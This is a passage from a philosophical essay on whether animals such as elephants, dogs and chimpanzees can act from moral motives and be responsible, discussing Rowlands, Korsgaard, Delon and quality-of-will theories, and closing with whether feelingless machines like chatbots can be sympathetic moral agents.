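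Rowlands traces this view to a chain of ideas. People who can scrutinise their motives have control over them. It therefore makes sense to say that they ought to follow or resist those motives, because "ought" applies only to what someone can do. Only motives that someone ought to follow or resist are moral. An animal such as Grace cannot scrutinise its motives, so on this view it has no control over them and they cannot be moral.

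The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends an influential version of this view. In a passage that Rowlands quotes, she grants that an animal acting on instinct is aware of the object of its fear or desire as something to avoid or pursue. A human being is also aware that she is afraid and that her fear inclines her to run, so she can ask whether she should. For Korsgaard, the essence of morality is this ability to judge what we ought to do and to act on that judgment, not altruism.

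This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks sympathy is enough, because sympathy often leads to the wrong action. The participants in Batson's waiting-list experiment who moved the sick girl up could at least have stopped to ask whether this was fair. If Grace's sympathy for one calf led her to push another aside, only some other feeling could stop her. According to Simoneau-Gilbert's *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (2025), Korsgaard thinks that emotions can help us perceive reasons. But we still have to decide what to do about those reasons, and on her view a creature that cannot do this is not acting morally.

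Rowlands replies that thinking about our motives does not give us control over them. Marlow can ask whether he should act on a motive, but something also moves him to answer as he does. His answer might be different if he were a guard at Abu Ghraib, and he might hardly notice how the place was influencing him. He therefore has no more control over his evaluations than Myshkin has over his feelings. Evaluating those evaluations would only raise the same problem. Rowlands uses the term "miracle-of-the-meta" for the mistake of thinking that reflection gives us this control.

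This is a good argument against the claim that scrutiny is enough for control, but it does not show that control is possible without scrutiny. A car key is not enough to start a car with an empty tank, but the driver still needs it. Rowlands is aware of this gap, and argues directly only that scrutiny is not enough to make a motive moral. He adds that the reasons it isn't enough suggest that it isn't necessary either.

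A follower of Korsgaard could also say that control comes in degrees. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice may make the same slip both times, but checking still catches many errors. Likewise, Marlow's second thoughts have causes he does not control, but they give him a chance to correct his first thoughts, and Myshkin has no such chance. Rowlands could answer that this makes Marlow more accurate but not more moral, and that Myshkin's module may be just as accurate without any checking. The two sides would then disagree about whether morality requires only the right response to others' trouble or also the ability to correct oneself.

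Simoneau-Gilbert objects that Korsgaard's standard excludes young children. Up to the age of about nine, children tend to treat the rule against harming members of another group as more like a convention, so they do not fully grasp that moral rules protect everyone. By Korsgaard's standard, then, a five-year-old who shows great concern for her classmates would not be acting morally. Korsgaard could accept this, or say that the capacity to reflect grows gradually and counts as moral agency only once it has developed far enough. Simoneau-Gilbert admits that the second answer is possible, but thinks it would be hard to say how developed the capacity must be.

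Another tradition, which Rowlands associates with Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, holds that only those who can *give* reasons can have them. Myshkin would then have no reasons, because he cannot explain himself by saying "I did it because she was in pain". Rowlands thinks this view is circular. Its defenders try to explain the content of reasons by what people do in a shared practice, but what people are doing depends on their intentions, which already have content.

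### Control without self-reflection

Rowlands concludes that moral motivation does not require control, and that moral responsibility depends on understanding. Delon suspects that relaxing the requirements for moral motives also relaxes those for responsibility. In *Moral Animals?*, Hooley wonders whether we can leave out control altogether. He imagines an addict who understands her actions and their consequences but can hardly stop herself. Rowlands's account implies that she is responsible, but Hooley doubts that she is. He also points out that Rowlands gives moral importance to his dog Hugo's ability to hold back a desire that conflicts with concern for others. If that ability matters morally, then so does some kind of control, and dogs have it.

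Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, tries to explain what this control could be. She agrees with Rowlands that scrutiny is not enough for control, but argues that we often exercise control without scrutiny. We choose our exact path home, or how to swing a bat, without noticing that we are choosing, and it seems we could have chosen slightly differently. She explains this by agent causation, the theory that an agent can start an action without anything making that action inevitable. Motives incline the agent in different directions, and the agent selects among them, often unconsciously.

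Schrynemakers applies this to a dog that pulled an injured dog from a highway. The rescuer's fear was a reason to run away, and her concern was a reason to help. She also had to decide when to run into the traffic, how long to keep trying, and whether to continue when a truck was coming. Schrynemakers argues that in doing so the dog unconsciously selected some motives over others. Since she could have chosen differently, it makes sense to say there was something she should have done, and if concern moved her, she acted morally. But she was not aware of her reasons as reasons, so she does not deserve praise.

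This preserves the link between what a dog ought to do and what it can do, which Rowlands gives up. But agent causation is controversial, partly because it is hard to see how a selection that nothing settles in advance differs from chance. It is also unclear how anyone could distinguish a dog that selects among her motives from one whose strongest motive determines what she does. Hugo's self-restraint is easier to test, since we could give him a chance to take a puppy's food and see whether he holds back. If he does, though, his concern may just be stronger than his hunger, and Rowlands could describe this without mentioning control.

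### Animals that cannot read minds

Many philosophers assume that a moral creature must be able to attribute thoughts and feelings to others, an ability psychologists call mindreading. Monsó accepts most of Rowlands's framework but rejects this assumption. In *Morality without mindreading*, Monsó notes that researchers have found seemingly moral behaviour in many species, from rats to elephants, but only limited and disputed evidence of mindreading, mostly in great apes and members of the crow family. If morality required mindreading, most of these animals might not count as moral.

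She therefore considers "behaviour readers", animals that can classify and predict what others do but have no idea that others have minds. A chimpanzee of this kind could see another with pursed lips and bristling hair, classify this as a threat and expect a charge, without thinking that the other was angry. For Monsó, an animal has "minimal moral empathy" if it can detect distress behaviour and a reliable mechanism then produces an emotion directed at that behaviour. The emotion must include an urge to change the situation and track a moral claim, such as "this distress is bad". Because of this urge, minimal moral empathy is closer to sympathy than its name suggests.

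This does not make every helpful animal moral. Monsó says that ants who free a trapped nestmate certainly benefit it, but that we can't call their behaviour moral until we know what motivates it. The philosopher Florian Cova, like Vasconcelos and colleagues, requires more than Monsó does. He thinks that helping for good reasons means caring about the other, and that caring requires understanding that the other has interests. Monsó thinks that representing another's wellbeing may be enough for moral behaviour, but that an animal can behave morally without it.

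It is less clear that an emotion directed at distress *behaviour* amounts to concern for another animal. An animal that is upset by whimpering and wants to change the situation might be just as content if the whimpering stopped because the victim had died, in which case its emotion would be personal distress. The Chilean dog's companion also lay unconscious, so it presumably showed no distress behaviour to respond to. Monsó presents minimal moral empathy as one possible kind of moral empathy, so these cases do not refute her, but they suggest that sympathy usually involves more than an emotion directed at distress behaviour.

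Simoneau-Gilbert objects that distress behaviour matters morally only as a sign of suffering, and that it is sometimes a misleading sign. In one of her examples, a dog jumps into a lake to rescue children who are screaming with delight. In another, a dog comforts a woman who is pretending to cry. Both dogs are mistaken about the facts, which Rowlands's definition allows for. Simoneau-Gilbert thinks it makes more sense to describe each dog as responding to *someone* it takes to be suffering than to a noise.

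### Feeling that suffering is bad

On her own account, emotional contagion can make an animal aware of the badness of another's suffering, even if the animal cannot think "suffering is bad". The animal must recognise that the other is suffering and must itself suffer, with its feeling changing as the other's does.

The agent also does not need to want to help. Simoneau-Gilbert imagines four-month-old twins, Emma and Liam. Emma has frequent ear infections, and when she cries, Liam watches her, grows uneasy and then starts crying too. Psychologists have not observed babies under six months trying to help anyone, but Simoneau-Gilbert thinks Liam's response is already morally relevant. She would call even newborns moral agents to some degree, though in her usage a moral agent need not be responsible.

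This requires more of Liam than emotional contagion usually does. He has to tell himself apart from his sister and recognise that she is suffering, which a baby who catches another's crying need not do. It is also unclear why catching Emma's misery should make him aware that *hers* is bad. He finds his own misery unpleasant, but so does someone with personal distress. And if he has no urge to help, he is not acting from sympathy, even if he is aware that her misery is bad. At most, Simoneau-Gilbert has described one part of sympathy, a way for a creature that cannot make moral judgments to feel that another's suffering is bad.

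The philosopher Beth Dixon thinks that animals lack a morally important kind of empathy because they cannot make the judgments it requires. As Simoneau-Gilbert reports, Dixon argues in *Animals, Emotion, and Morality* (2008) that these include the judgments that the other's suffering is serious and undeserved, and that one is vulnerable to similar suffering oneself. Aristotle defines pity in much the same way in his *Rhetoric*. Dixon thinks such empathy can be praiseworthy because it is directed at the right individuals in the right circumstances.

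Judgments like these do improve sympathy. A nurse who is as upset by a patient's complaint about the soup as by his chest pains is not a model of sympathy, and neither is someone who feels sorrier for a burglar who cut his hand on a window than for the family he was robbing.

But an animal could respond more strongly to worse injuries without judging that they are worse. Judging whether someone deserves to suffer is much harder for an animal, since it requires some idea of fault. It also seems less necessary, since people sympathise with a friend who has a hangover even though he brought it on himself, and there is usually nothing wrong with their sympathy.

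Part of the dispute is about what makes an emotion "moral". Simoneau-Gilbert draws on a list by Cova, Julien Deonna and David Sander of ways an emotion may be moral. For example, it may evaluate something as right or wrong, give us access to moral facts, motivate good actions, or be open to praise and blame. Dixon's requirements suit emotions that contain moral judgments or deserve praise. Rowlands and Simoneau-Gilbert can agree that animals lack such emotions and still think some animal emotions are moral in another sense.

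### Would a character trait help?

A reliable mechanism might make behaviour fit morality without making it moral. Kant had a similar worry about human sympathy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes people who help others without a selfish motive because they enjoy spreading happiness. He says that their actions deserve praise and encouragement but have no true moral worth, because such an inclination leads to the right action only when circumstances happen to be favourable. The philosopher Barbara Herman later gave the example of a sympathetic person who wants to help someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, even though the person with the load may be a thief.

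Rowlands could reply that a really reliable module would not lead anyone to help the thief. But something besides reliability seems to be missing. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois and lost consciousness. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, growled at other gorillas that came near, and carried him to the staff. Hooley mentions the sceptical explanation that she may have mistaken the boy for a toy, because staff had used stuffed toys to train her in mothering.

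If the sceptics are right, and her training was so thorough that she would do the same for any injured child, her response would be reliable and would conform to morality. But she would also do it for a stuffed toy. On Rowlands's account, this is not moral behaviour because, even if she felt something as she carried the boy, her feeling could be fitting without any moral claim about his injury being true. The content of her emotion disqualifies her, and making her response more reliable would not change that content.

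Requiring that sympathy come from a character trait does very little to solve the problem if a trait is only a stable disposition. An animal with a mechanism that reliably produces a response already has a stable disposition to respond. The trained Binti Jua has such a disposition, and so do Kant's sympathetic people, whose warmth is part of their temperament.

A virtue in Rowlands's sense would do more than fitting emotions alone, because it also includes fitting judgments. Aristotle would add practical wisdom. A woman with this kind of compassion would wonder why someone was carrying something heavy out of a museum in the middle of the night. But wondering whether she should help means reflecting on her inclination, which Myshkin cannot do. The virtue therefore deals with Kant's worry by bringing back the requirement of reflection that Rowlands wanted to remove.

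A trait could also fall between these two. A dog might try to pull a swimmer out of a lake, notice that she keeps pushing it away, and stop. If it regularly adjusts its help in this way, its sympathy is more discriminating than a fixed urge to pull people out of the water, and it never has to ask whether it ought to help. This makes the dog less likely to do harm, but it would still help the thief, and Korsgaard would still deny that it was acting on a judgment about what it ought to do.

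The landlord's case suggests that a single act of sympathy may not need a trait behind it. His tenant's cough may have moved him only by chance that evening, but it was no accident that his concern led him to let her stay.

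## Whether moral motivation brings responsibility with it

Most people would give the landlord some credit for letting his sick tenant stay, because he did it out of pity. If the elephant Grace stayed with Eleanor for the same kind of reason, it isn't obvious why she should get none. Rowlands thinks that Grace may have acted for a moral reason but that praising her for it would be inappropriate. In *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024), Delon argues that it is hard to hold both views.

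According to an influential group of theories, people are responsible for an act when it expresses their quality of will, meaning their goodwill, ill will or indifference. If concern for Eleanor moved Grace to help, her act expressed goodwill, so she was responsible for it on these theories. Delon calls accepting this conclusion the liberal horn of a dilemma. The conservative horn is to insist that Grace was not responsible and concede that her motive was moral only in some weaker sense. So animals are either more responsible or less moral than Rowlands says. Ring similarly objects in *The Moral Agency of Animals* that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them.

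### Huckleberry Finn

Delon's dilemma matters only if quality-of-will theories are plausible. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defended one in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using the example of Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him escape is wrong. When he has a chance to turn Jim in, he thinks he ought to, but he can't bring himself to do it and considers this a weakness.

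Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person and his friend, which is what makes it right to protect him. Philosophers call concern for whatever makes an act right moral concern *de re*. Moral concern *de dicto* is concern for doing what is right because it is right. Huck's concern for doing what is right would have led him to betray Jim. Kant's honest shopkeeper, by contrast, deserves credit only if he charges fair prices because he thinks it is his duty.

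*In Praise of Animals*, by Borchert and Dewey, gives the general form of such theories, on which someone is praiseworthy for an act if and only if the act is right and they did it for the reasons that make it right. Borchert and Dewey mention Arpaly's example of a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* about and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. He seems to deserve credit for helping them even though doing so goes against his principles.

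Some philosophers disagree about Huck. Delon cites Zoë Johnson King, who thinks Huck does the right thing by accident because he has no idea that it is right. In her view, an act has moral worth only if the person does the right thing deliberately. But Rowlands cannot use this view to show that Grace acted morally without being praiseworthy, because it implies that Grace's behaviour was not moral at all.

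### Why Arpaly excludes dogs

Arpaly does not think responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's motives, so she can't exclude animals on that ground. She argues instead that a dog cannot grasp or even track such things as increasing utility, respect for persons or friendship. On her view, a dog may act for reasons, but not for moral ones, so it is a mistake to call it vicious for ignoring them.

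Borchert and Dewey think Arpaly asks for the kind of intellectual sophistication that she says Huck doesn't need. Most people couldn't explain what a person is in the philosophical sense, but they can still respect one another. Borchert and Dewey also think dogs can track more than Arpaly allows. The Chilean dog could have brought its injured companion food or dragged it to a quieter part of the road, but instead it dragged its companion off the road. Dogs also treat their friends differently from strangers, and can be protective or even jealous of them.

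The example of the road seems weak to me. Borchert and Dewey say that the dog chose the act with the highest expected utility, but it may simply have pulled its companion away from the cars. Their better argument is that animals don't need any of Arpaly's three concepts if they can respond to another's pain, which is morally relevant by itself. They give the example of Scarlett, a cat who got her five kittens out of a burning building and suffered burns all over her body. She acted partly because the kittens would otherwise have suffered, which is also part of why the act was right. Borchert and Dewey therefore think she deserves some praise, though humans can deserve praise for many more kinds of acts because they respond to more kinds of reasons.

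Even this requires Scarlett to respond to her kittens' pain as theirs, not just to noise or her own distress. No experiment has clearly shown such a response, even in rats that free trapped cagemates. But if an animal does respond this way, its lack of the concepts Arpaly lists no longer seems a good reason to deny it all credit.

### Rejecting quality of will

Rowlands could avoid the dilemma by rejecting quality-of-will theories. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, accepts Rowlands's category of moral subjects but thinks responsibility requires more. He notes that people often act morally out of habit, without thinking, and we still hold them responsible. For example, if a man lets a heavy door swing shut behind him out of habit and it hits someone on crutches, we can blame him because he could have decided to look behind him. Musschenga thinks animals can also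 interrupt their habits, but not deliberately, so they are not responsible for them.

Musschenga's position is consistent, so not everyone has to choose one of the dilemma's horns. Delon acknowledges that his argument depends on quality of will, but he thinks that anyone who sets demanding conditions for responsibility needs to explain why the conditions for moral motives should be so much weaker.

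Rowlands answers with examples of people who have moral motives without being responsible. He imagines Hitler in a world where everything is determined in advance, so that nobody is responsible for anything. It would still be very odd to deny that Hitler's motives were morally bad. Delon agrees about the motives, but points out that if we judge them without asking whether Hitler controlled them, it is natural to judge his responsibility in the same way. Hitler would then be responsible because of the ill will he showed. The example therefore does not show that someone can have moral motives without being responsible.

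### Praise without blame

Other philosophers accept that some animals are responsible. Ferrin, in *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible*, argues that some animals have the capacities that humans need for moral action. According to Delon, the main one is empathy, which Ferrin takes to include sharing others' feelings and understanding them. She admits that the communication barrier may make it hard for humans to hold animals responsible. But she thinks animals may be accountable to one another, since some seem to feel resentment, gratitude and forgiveness.

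Jennifer Burgis, in a 2018 dissertation that Delon discusses, argues that animals can deserve praise but not blame. Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin give a respectable argument for such an asymmetry. They think we can blame people only if they could have done otherwise, but can praise them for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if they had no alternative. A mother who loves her child too much to leave him in a burning house deserves praise for going back for him, even if she couldn't have stayed outside. An elephant might deserve praise in the same way. Rowlands can't use this argument, though, because he doesn't think moral evaluation depends on control.

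People also have practical reasons for praising animals more readily than blaming them. An animal's motives are often hard to identify, and undeserved blame usually does more harm than undeserved praise. Delon points out that these are reasons to be careful about what we say and do, and don't affect what the animal deserves.

A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the asymmetry. Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male, tried to lead a female called Lola away from their group. When she repeatedly failed to follow, he attacked her, and she died of her injuries. If Grace showed goodwill towards Eleanor, Duane seems to have shown at least indifference towards Lola. An animal that kills for food has the excuse that it can't live any other way, but Duane doesn't have that excuse. Chimpanzees can also hold back their impulses, so it isn't obvious that he had no alternative.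 Someone who wants to praise Grace without blaming Duane needs to say what he lacked that she had, or why he needed more control to be blameworthy than she needed to be praiseworthy.

### Dogs that object to rough play

Other philosophers look at how members of a group treat one another. Behdadi argues in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* that a moral agent is anyone who takes part in a moral responsibility practice. Participants expect certain behaviour of one another, object when someone falls short, and respond to objections by explaining, making excuses or apologising.

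Behdadi argues that dogs and their relatives hold one another responsible when they play. Dogs invite each other to play by bowing. When a dog called Jethro bit his playmate Zeke too hard, Zeke stopped playing. Jethro bowed again, which Behdadi interprets as an apology and an assurance that he was only playing. Dogs avoid or chase off playmates that are repeatedly too rough, but tolerate mistakes by the young, much as people make allowances for toddlers.

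One objection is that dogs follow these rules only because they don't want to be bitten or left out. Behdadi replies that play rarely turns into a real fight, even when one dog is much bigger and has little to fear from the other. Another objection is that dogs can't give reasons. But people can sometimes give reasons without words. When one customer bumps into another in a cafeteria queue, the second can demand an explanation with a pained look, and the first can give one by raising their hands.

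These arguments make it fairly plausible that dogs are accountable to each other for how they play. But a rule against biting too hard doesn't oblige dogs to show sympathy. To show that Grace was accountable for how she treated Eleanor, we would need evidence that elephants expect one another to stay with the dying and object when others leave. Grace's family walked off, and nobody knows whether any elephant blamed them for it.

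### What an angry animal expects

Simoneau-Gilbert draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which inspired most quality-of-will theories. Strawson calls feelings such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the goodwill or ill will that people show us. Anger can also be a reactive attitude, which arises when someone fails to behave as we expected, and by showing it we tell them that we want them to behave differently. Simoneau-Gilbert argues that an animal that growls at a companion for hurting it may be expressing a simple form of blame.

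One could object that animals get angry only because something has frustrated them. If my printer stops working, I may swear at it because I expected it to print, but I don't think it has wronged me. A chimpanzee's anger would count as blame only if it involved an expectation about how its companion *ought* to behave, not just a prediction.

Simoneau-Gilbert replies that animals don't get equally angry at everyone who gets in their way. Adult chimpanzees let infants climb on them and take food from their hands. At a sanctuary in Florida, chimpanzees also tolerate Knuckles, who has cerebral palsy and seems unaware of what the others expect of him. The chimpanzees may be distinguishing those who can meet their expectations from those who can't. She also points out that chimpanzees often reconcile after a fight by seeking each other out and embracing, which people don't do with objects that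 frustrate them. Primates also show more signs of stress after fighting with a close companion.

I think reconciliation shows that these animals value the relationship, but not that they think anyone has done wrong. The evidence from tolerance is a bit stronger, though Simoneau-Gilbert admits that the adults may simply be responding to size or weakness. It would be useful to know whether a chimpanzee gets angrier when a companion hurts it on purpose than when one hurts it just as badly by accident.

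### Delon's ways out

Delon considers several ways to soften the claim that animals are responsible, such as saying that responsibility comes in degrees. Grace might be slightly responsible, and deserve only slight praise, because she had a little of the understanding that full responsibility requires. But people find it hard to keep their praise and blame that slight. Owners scold their dogs, and parents get really angry with toddlers. Delon also suspects that if an animal's responsibility is slight enough to ignore, the animal's motives were less moral than we thought.

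Another option is to separate attributability from accountability, which the philosopher Gary Watson called two "faces" of responsibility. Watson argues that we can hold someone accountable only if they can understand what we are demanding of them. Grace's help could then reflect well on her even if she could not have understood such a demand.

Delon also suggests that animals might follow norms that are not moral. Several primates, and perhaps dogs and crows, seem to follow social rules. We could judge how well they follow them without judging them morally, just as Aristotle credits a horse with excellence for standing firm in battle. This proposal accepts the conservative horn, because it replaces moral subjects with "normative animals". I doubt it works for sympathy. If Grace wanted Eleanor's suffering to end, she may not have been following any rule of her group, and her motive seems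 moral in an ordinary sense.

Delon began the article suspicious of such distinctions but ended up inclined to accept them. He concludes that, if quality-of-will theories are right, we can judge animals' excellences and faults but should not hold them accountable. Rowlands must still concede that if Grace's act reflects well on her, she is responsible for it in one sense, and it is no longer clear why we shouldn't praise her.

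### Character, mechanism and the single act

Theories of responsibility differ in whether they require a sympathetic character, a sympathetic mechanism or only a single act of concern. Two agents from earlier sections illustrate these differences. The elephant feels concern for others that fall, but her fear of being left behind is usually stronger. If one evening her concern is stronger and she stays, she has the mechanism without the settled trait. Agent A helps only to end its own distress. If it lives where it can never get away, it has a settled habit of helping but no mechanism that produces concern.

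Watson's appraisal of character requires the most. As Delon explains, it is based on someone's purposes, choices, cares and commitments. The timid elephant's one evening is weak evidence of what she cares about, especially given all the evenings she left. Agent A doesn't get credit for sympathy either, despite its long record, because its purpose is always its own relief. So Watson's appraisal requires something like a trait, but one that includes what the agent cares about and not just what it regularly does. Watson thinks it applies only to beings with the moral capacity to adopt and pursue ends, and that animals lack this capacity. Delon, who proposes judging animals' characters, therefore uses Watson's distinction but rejects his view of animals.

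John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in a 1998 book on responsibility and control, look instead at the mechanism that produced the act. On their theory, as Borchert and Dewey summarise it, responsibility requires that the mechanism respond to reasons well enough and be the agent's own. By "mechanism" they mean only the way the act came about, which need not be a separate part of the mind. To test whether it responds to reasons, we imagine the same mechanism operating when the reasons to act are different.

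The timid elephant may pass this test for the evening she stayed. If the process that kept her there would have let her leave had the other elephant only been lying down to sleep, then it responds to at least one relevant reason. The evenings when she left don't count against her, because a different process, fear, made her leave. Agent A's mechanism also responds to a reason, but that reason is whether A can escape, not whether anyone needs help, so it isn't a moral one.

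Whether the mechanism is the elephant's own is a harder question. This condition is meant to exclude cases like Rowlands's "Rosebud", in which hypnosis has implanted the desire to mop the floor. Borchert and Dewey argue that ownership can't require people to approve of their mechanisms after reflection, because few people have ever thought about them, and Huck disapproves of his. On the account they prefer, a desire is someone's own if it belongs to an unconscious learning system that shapes how they act and feel. Many animals have such a system. Fischer and Ravizza's condition is more demanding, though it doesn't require that sort of reflection. People meet it by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices have effects and as fair targets of praise and blame. An elephant has probably never seen herself this way.

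The timid elephant's case for praise is strongest under quality-of-will theories. If concern moved her to stay that evening, her act expressed goodwill, whether or not she has a settled trait. Agent A's help never expresses goodwill towards the victim, however often it helps. Past behaviour can still affect *how much* praise someone deserves. Arpaly thinks this depends on how deep the person's concern is, which is partly a matter of what it would take to stop them acting on it. The elephant has often left, which suggests that her concern is fairly shallow or that her fear is very strong.

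David Shoemaker, whose account Simoneau-Gilbert summarises, distinguishes three senses of "quality of will": quality of character, quality of judgment and quality of regard. Someone who deliberately steps on another person's foot shows poor regard by ignoring how things are for that person. A single act can show good or poor regard, whereas a theory that judges quality of character needs evidence of a trait, much as Watson's does. Regard is the easiest of the three to attribute to animals.

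On Behdadi's theory, an animal needs stable dispositions to take part in a responsibility practice. It must be disposed to follow its group's rules, to object when others break them and to respond when others object to its own behaviour. The theory does not require that concern produce these dispositions. Agent A could therefore be a full member of such a practice even though it helps for the wrong reason. The timid elephant's one evening of concern would not make her a member.

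On a quality-of-will theory, then, we could credit Grace with what she did for Eleanor without settling whether she had a sympathetic character.

### Children who do harm

Small children can show obvious concern or spite before anyone thinks they are fully responsible. Strawson says that parents have to compromise between managing a child and treating the child as someone who can deserve resentment or gratitude, and that the balance shifts as the child grows. This makes sense if responsibility develops gradually. His account doesn't help much with Grace, because nobody is preparing her to become a responsible adult.

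Behdadi exempts young children from human responsibility practices, but counts some adult dogs as moral agents because they take part in canine ones. So a dog can be a moral agent while a two-year-old who comforts her playmate is not. This sounds odd, but Behdadi could reply that the dog meets the standards of dogs, while the child does not yet meet those of human adults. It is also less odd if children can already be responsible in some social settings, as some philosophers think. For example, a toddler may already know that other toddlers will object if she takes their toys.

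Rowlands also appeals to the case of James Bulger, a toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in Merseyside in 1993. He thinks the boys were too young to be morally responsible but had plainly evil motives, and concludes that someone can have moral motives without responsibility. Delon replies that an English court did hold the boys responsible, presumably in part because of their motives, and that children become moral agents gradually. If the boys were not responsible, he thinks we may also have to ask whether their motives were pathological rather than immoral. He adds that people may have reasons to judge children's motives that do not apply to animals, such as teaching children to become responsible. These objections make the case a poor basis for conclusions about elephants, though they do not prove that Rowlands is wrong about the boys.

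### Psychopaths

Psychopaths seem to present the opposite problem from Grace. They can say what morality requires, and they know that their victims suffer, but the suffering doesn't move them. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a psychopath's cruelty can reflect badly on him, because he can intend to hurt someone and can fail to show moral concern. They deny that the same is true of a vicious dog. But they exempt psychopaths from full responsibility, because psychopaths cannot respond to moral reasons.

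Delon finds it odd that we may judge the characters of psychopaths but not of animals if Rowlands is right that some animals respond to moral reasons. Fischer and Tognazzini could answer that judging someone's character requires only that the person can intend to wrong others, not that they can respond to moral reasons. But some chimpanzees and dolphins also seem to hurt others intentionally, so Fischer and Tognazzini would have to say that these animals intend to hurt their victims but not to *wrong* them, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

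Watson found a related puzzle in the case of Robert Harris, an American murderer who seemed to have no feeling for his victims. On Strawson's theory, blaming someone is a way of addressing a moral demand to him. If Harris could not take such a demand seriously, addressing it to him makes little sense, and being evil enough begins to look like an excuse. One response is to deny that responsibility requires being open to moral demands. Michael McKenna responds that Harris understood those demands well enough but rejected them. That may be true of Harris, but it is less convincing for a psychopath who can't see why anyone else's pain should matter to him.

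On a quality-of-will theory, the psychopath's indifference seems to be enough to make him blameworthy. But Grace's family walked away from Eleanor, a dying elephant, and few people would blame them. So these theories have to distinguish showing indifference from merely not showing concern. They could say that someone shows indifference only if he notices that another individual is suffering and gives it no weight. A psychopath can do that, but Grace's family may not have noticed that Eleanor was suffering, or may have cared but had a stronger reason to leave.

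## Whether a machine without feelings can be sympathetic

People who say that the elephant Grace was not responsible for what she did for Eleanor usually still assume that she felt something. A chatbot that tells a grieving user it is sorry may lack both responsibility and feeling.

This is a problem for the trait reading because we judge an animal's character partly by outward signs of emotion, such as Grace's calls and streaming glands. A chatbot gives us plenty of behaviour to observe, but its words are poor evidence of emotion. It learned to write from text by people who had emotions, so it could produce the same words whether or not it had any emotions itself.

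If sympathy is a psychological mechanism, it may require feeling. Hume's mechanism turns an idea of grief into grief, de Waal's starts with catching another's distress, and Nichols's Concern Mechanism produces an emotion. It's unclear whether any of these would still be a mechanism of sympathy without the feeling.

If sympathy is concern, a machine without feelings can be sympathetic only if it can have concern that it never feels. Concern need not be felt all the time, since a father's sympathy for his sick daughter lasts through meetings in which he feels nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a being could have concern without ever feeling it, and they mostly discuss this when asking whether machines can be moral agents.

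### Véliz's moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) asks in *Moral zombies* whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, but without feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are limited, real versions of zombies, because they already make some morally important decisions, such as whom to hire, and there is not enough evidence that they feel anything.

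Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
4. So they cannot act for moral reasons.
5. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
6. So moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

Sympathy already matters in step 4, before the argument reaches moral agency. Rowlands's moral subjects act for moral reasons, though they need not be responsible. If Véliz is right, a machine that feels nothing can't even be a moral subject. Her argument doesn't exclude Grace, who presumably can feel, though Véliz thinks moral agency may require more than feeling.

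In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The other's aching arms would give a person a reason to help, but Véliz says the situation only triggers an instruction in the robot, because it has no desire to relieve the strain and does not know what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance.

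Véliz agrees with Hume that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and that we also need passions. She also thinks that someone who has never felt pain can't understand what it means to hurt someone. They don't need to have felt the same pain, in her view, so a man can feel for a woman in labour.

*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, provides some evidence on the point about understanding. The study tested people born unable to feel pain. They were as good as others at recognising pain in faces, and they rated descriptions of painful situations much as others did. But when they watched clips of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, they rated the pain lower and were less upset than others. Their inability to feel pain therefore made a fairly limited difference. They could still feel fear and grief, so the study can't show what a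 being with no feelings at all would understand.

### What a functionalist would deny

Functionalists think a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does. They would deny the first premise, that only a being that can feel can value anything. On their view, valuing someone's relief from pain means keeping track of what would bring it, giving it weight against other aims, and acting accordingly.

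Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, takes a similar view of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can connect it to the reasons that make it wrong and apply those reasons to new cases. A teacher can test a student's understanding by asking questions, without knowing whether the student has a feeling of insight, which is often misleading. Semler also doubts that we understand others by extrapolating from our own feelings. For example, someone who has been sad but never depressed may annoy a depressed friend by claiming to know what depression is like.

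As for motivation, Semler points out that modern followers of Hume usually define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, rather than by how it feels. Hume partly anticipated this view in the *Treatise*, where he lists benevolence and kindness to children among the calm desires, which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation".

Semler argues that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no feeling, and then imagines a being that has only those. For example, a woman who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may have no particular feeling of wanting it. But it may not be possible for all of a being's desires to lack feeling, just as not all banknotes could be forgeries, because a forgery has to imitate a real one. Similarly, perhaps the father's sympathy during a meeting counts as sympathy only because he would feel a pang if he thought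 of his daughter. A functionalist would reply that it counts because he has left his phone on and cancelled a trip. Human examples can hardly settle this, because people who do such things out of concern nearly always feel the pang as well.

The animal experiments do not settle the question either. Midazolam made rats less likely to free their cagemates, but the drug presumably changes both how their anxiety feels and what it does in the brain. We therefore can't infer from the result whether the rats would still have helped if the anxiety had affected their brains in the same way without being felt.

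Rowlands's comparison with blindsight gives the functionalist some support. If someone with blindsight can, in a sense, see without visual experience, perhaps a machine can be sympathetic without felt concern. Rowlands could answer that sympathy, unlike seeing, involves minding what happens to someone, and that it's hard to say what minding would be without feeling.

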